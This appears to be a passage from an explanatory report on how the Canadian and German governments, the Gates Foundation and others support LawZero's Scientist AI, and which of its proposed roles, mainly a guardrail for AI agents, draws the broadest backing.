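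A Government of Canada briefing lists Safe AI for Humanity, the team behind the 2025 Scientist AI paper, among examples of safety research at the country's AI institutes. The team is at Mila, the Quebec institute that Bengio founded. The briefing also mentions a tool for reducing bias in AI, so the government is recognizing research in general rather than choosing Scientist AI over other designs.

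Support for LawZero became more specific during 2026. The declaration that Canada and Germany signed in February listed LawZero's work only as a "potential area for future cooperation", according to the Government of Canada. Five days later, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, announced the letter of intent and said that LawZero was raising money to expand to over 200 staff, Hemmadi (2026) reports. The two governments promised the money in September.

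The German digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, then endorsed the design itself, calling it an alternative to "potentially uncontrollable autonomous AI agents", as AFP reports in *Deutschland und Kanada wollen Entwicklung von KI "im Dienste des Menschen" vorantreiben*. Solomon also named Scientist AI, but he emphasised Canada's "sovereign AI capacity", meaning its ability to develop AI without depending on other countries. So if Scientist AI failed but left Canada with a data centre and a hundred skilled researchers, Solomon could still claim a partial success, while Wildberger would not have his alternative to agents.

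The Canadian government is promoting AI agents rather than trying to do without them. *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) promises all post-secondary students access to "trusted AI agents" and aims to raise the share of businesses using AI from 12% to 60% by 2034. The strategy treats distrust as an obstacle to adoption. Canada ranked 42nd of 47 countries for trust in AI systems, and half of Canadians regard AI as a threat to humanity.

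A guardrail fits this strategy well because it could make people more willing to use agents, but wider use could cancel out the safety benefit. If a guardrail halved accidents per business using AI while the share of businesses using AI rose from 12% to 60%, there would be two and a half times as many accidents overall.

The president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, has supported slower AI development without backing a particular technology. On the day of the Canadian and German announcement, she said she would invite the leading AI companies to discuss slowing down. Such talks could lead to restrictions that favour Scientist AI, or to a limit on computing power that also restricts it.

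### Which roles attract support

The guardrail appeals to the widest range of people. Even the forum writer who rejects the full plan wants the guardrail built, and a developer or bank could use one without giving up its agents or accepting Bengio's theory. So far, most supporters have expressed interest or approval but have not ordered one.

The largest sums come from governments. Wildberger justified Germany's share by citing the much more ambitious goal of creating an alternative to agents. The Gates Foundation backs the scientific role, although its grant to LawZero is for safety benchmarks and algorithms.

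Support for using Scientist AI in safety research is less direct. Anthropic expects evaluating ideas to become a bottleneck, which gives it a reason to want a trustworthy system to evaluate them but doesn't commit it to using LawZero's. Using Scientist AI as a permitted technology during a pause has the least official support, because governments have discussed slowing AI down but haven't agreed which kinds should continue.

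The fine-tuned guardrail is therefore the version of Scientist AI with the broadest support, though the 2026 safety proof does not cover it. Governments may fund the research needed to build the version covered by the proof, but funding an alternative to agents does not commit them to using it in place of agents.
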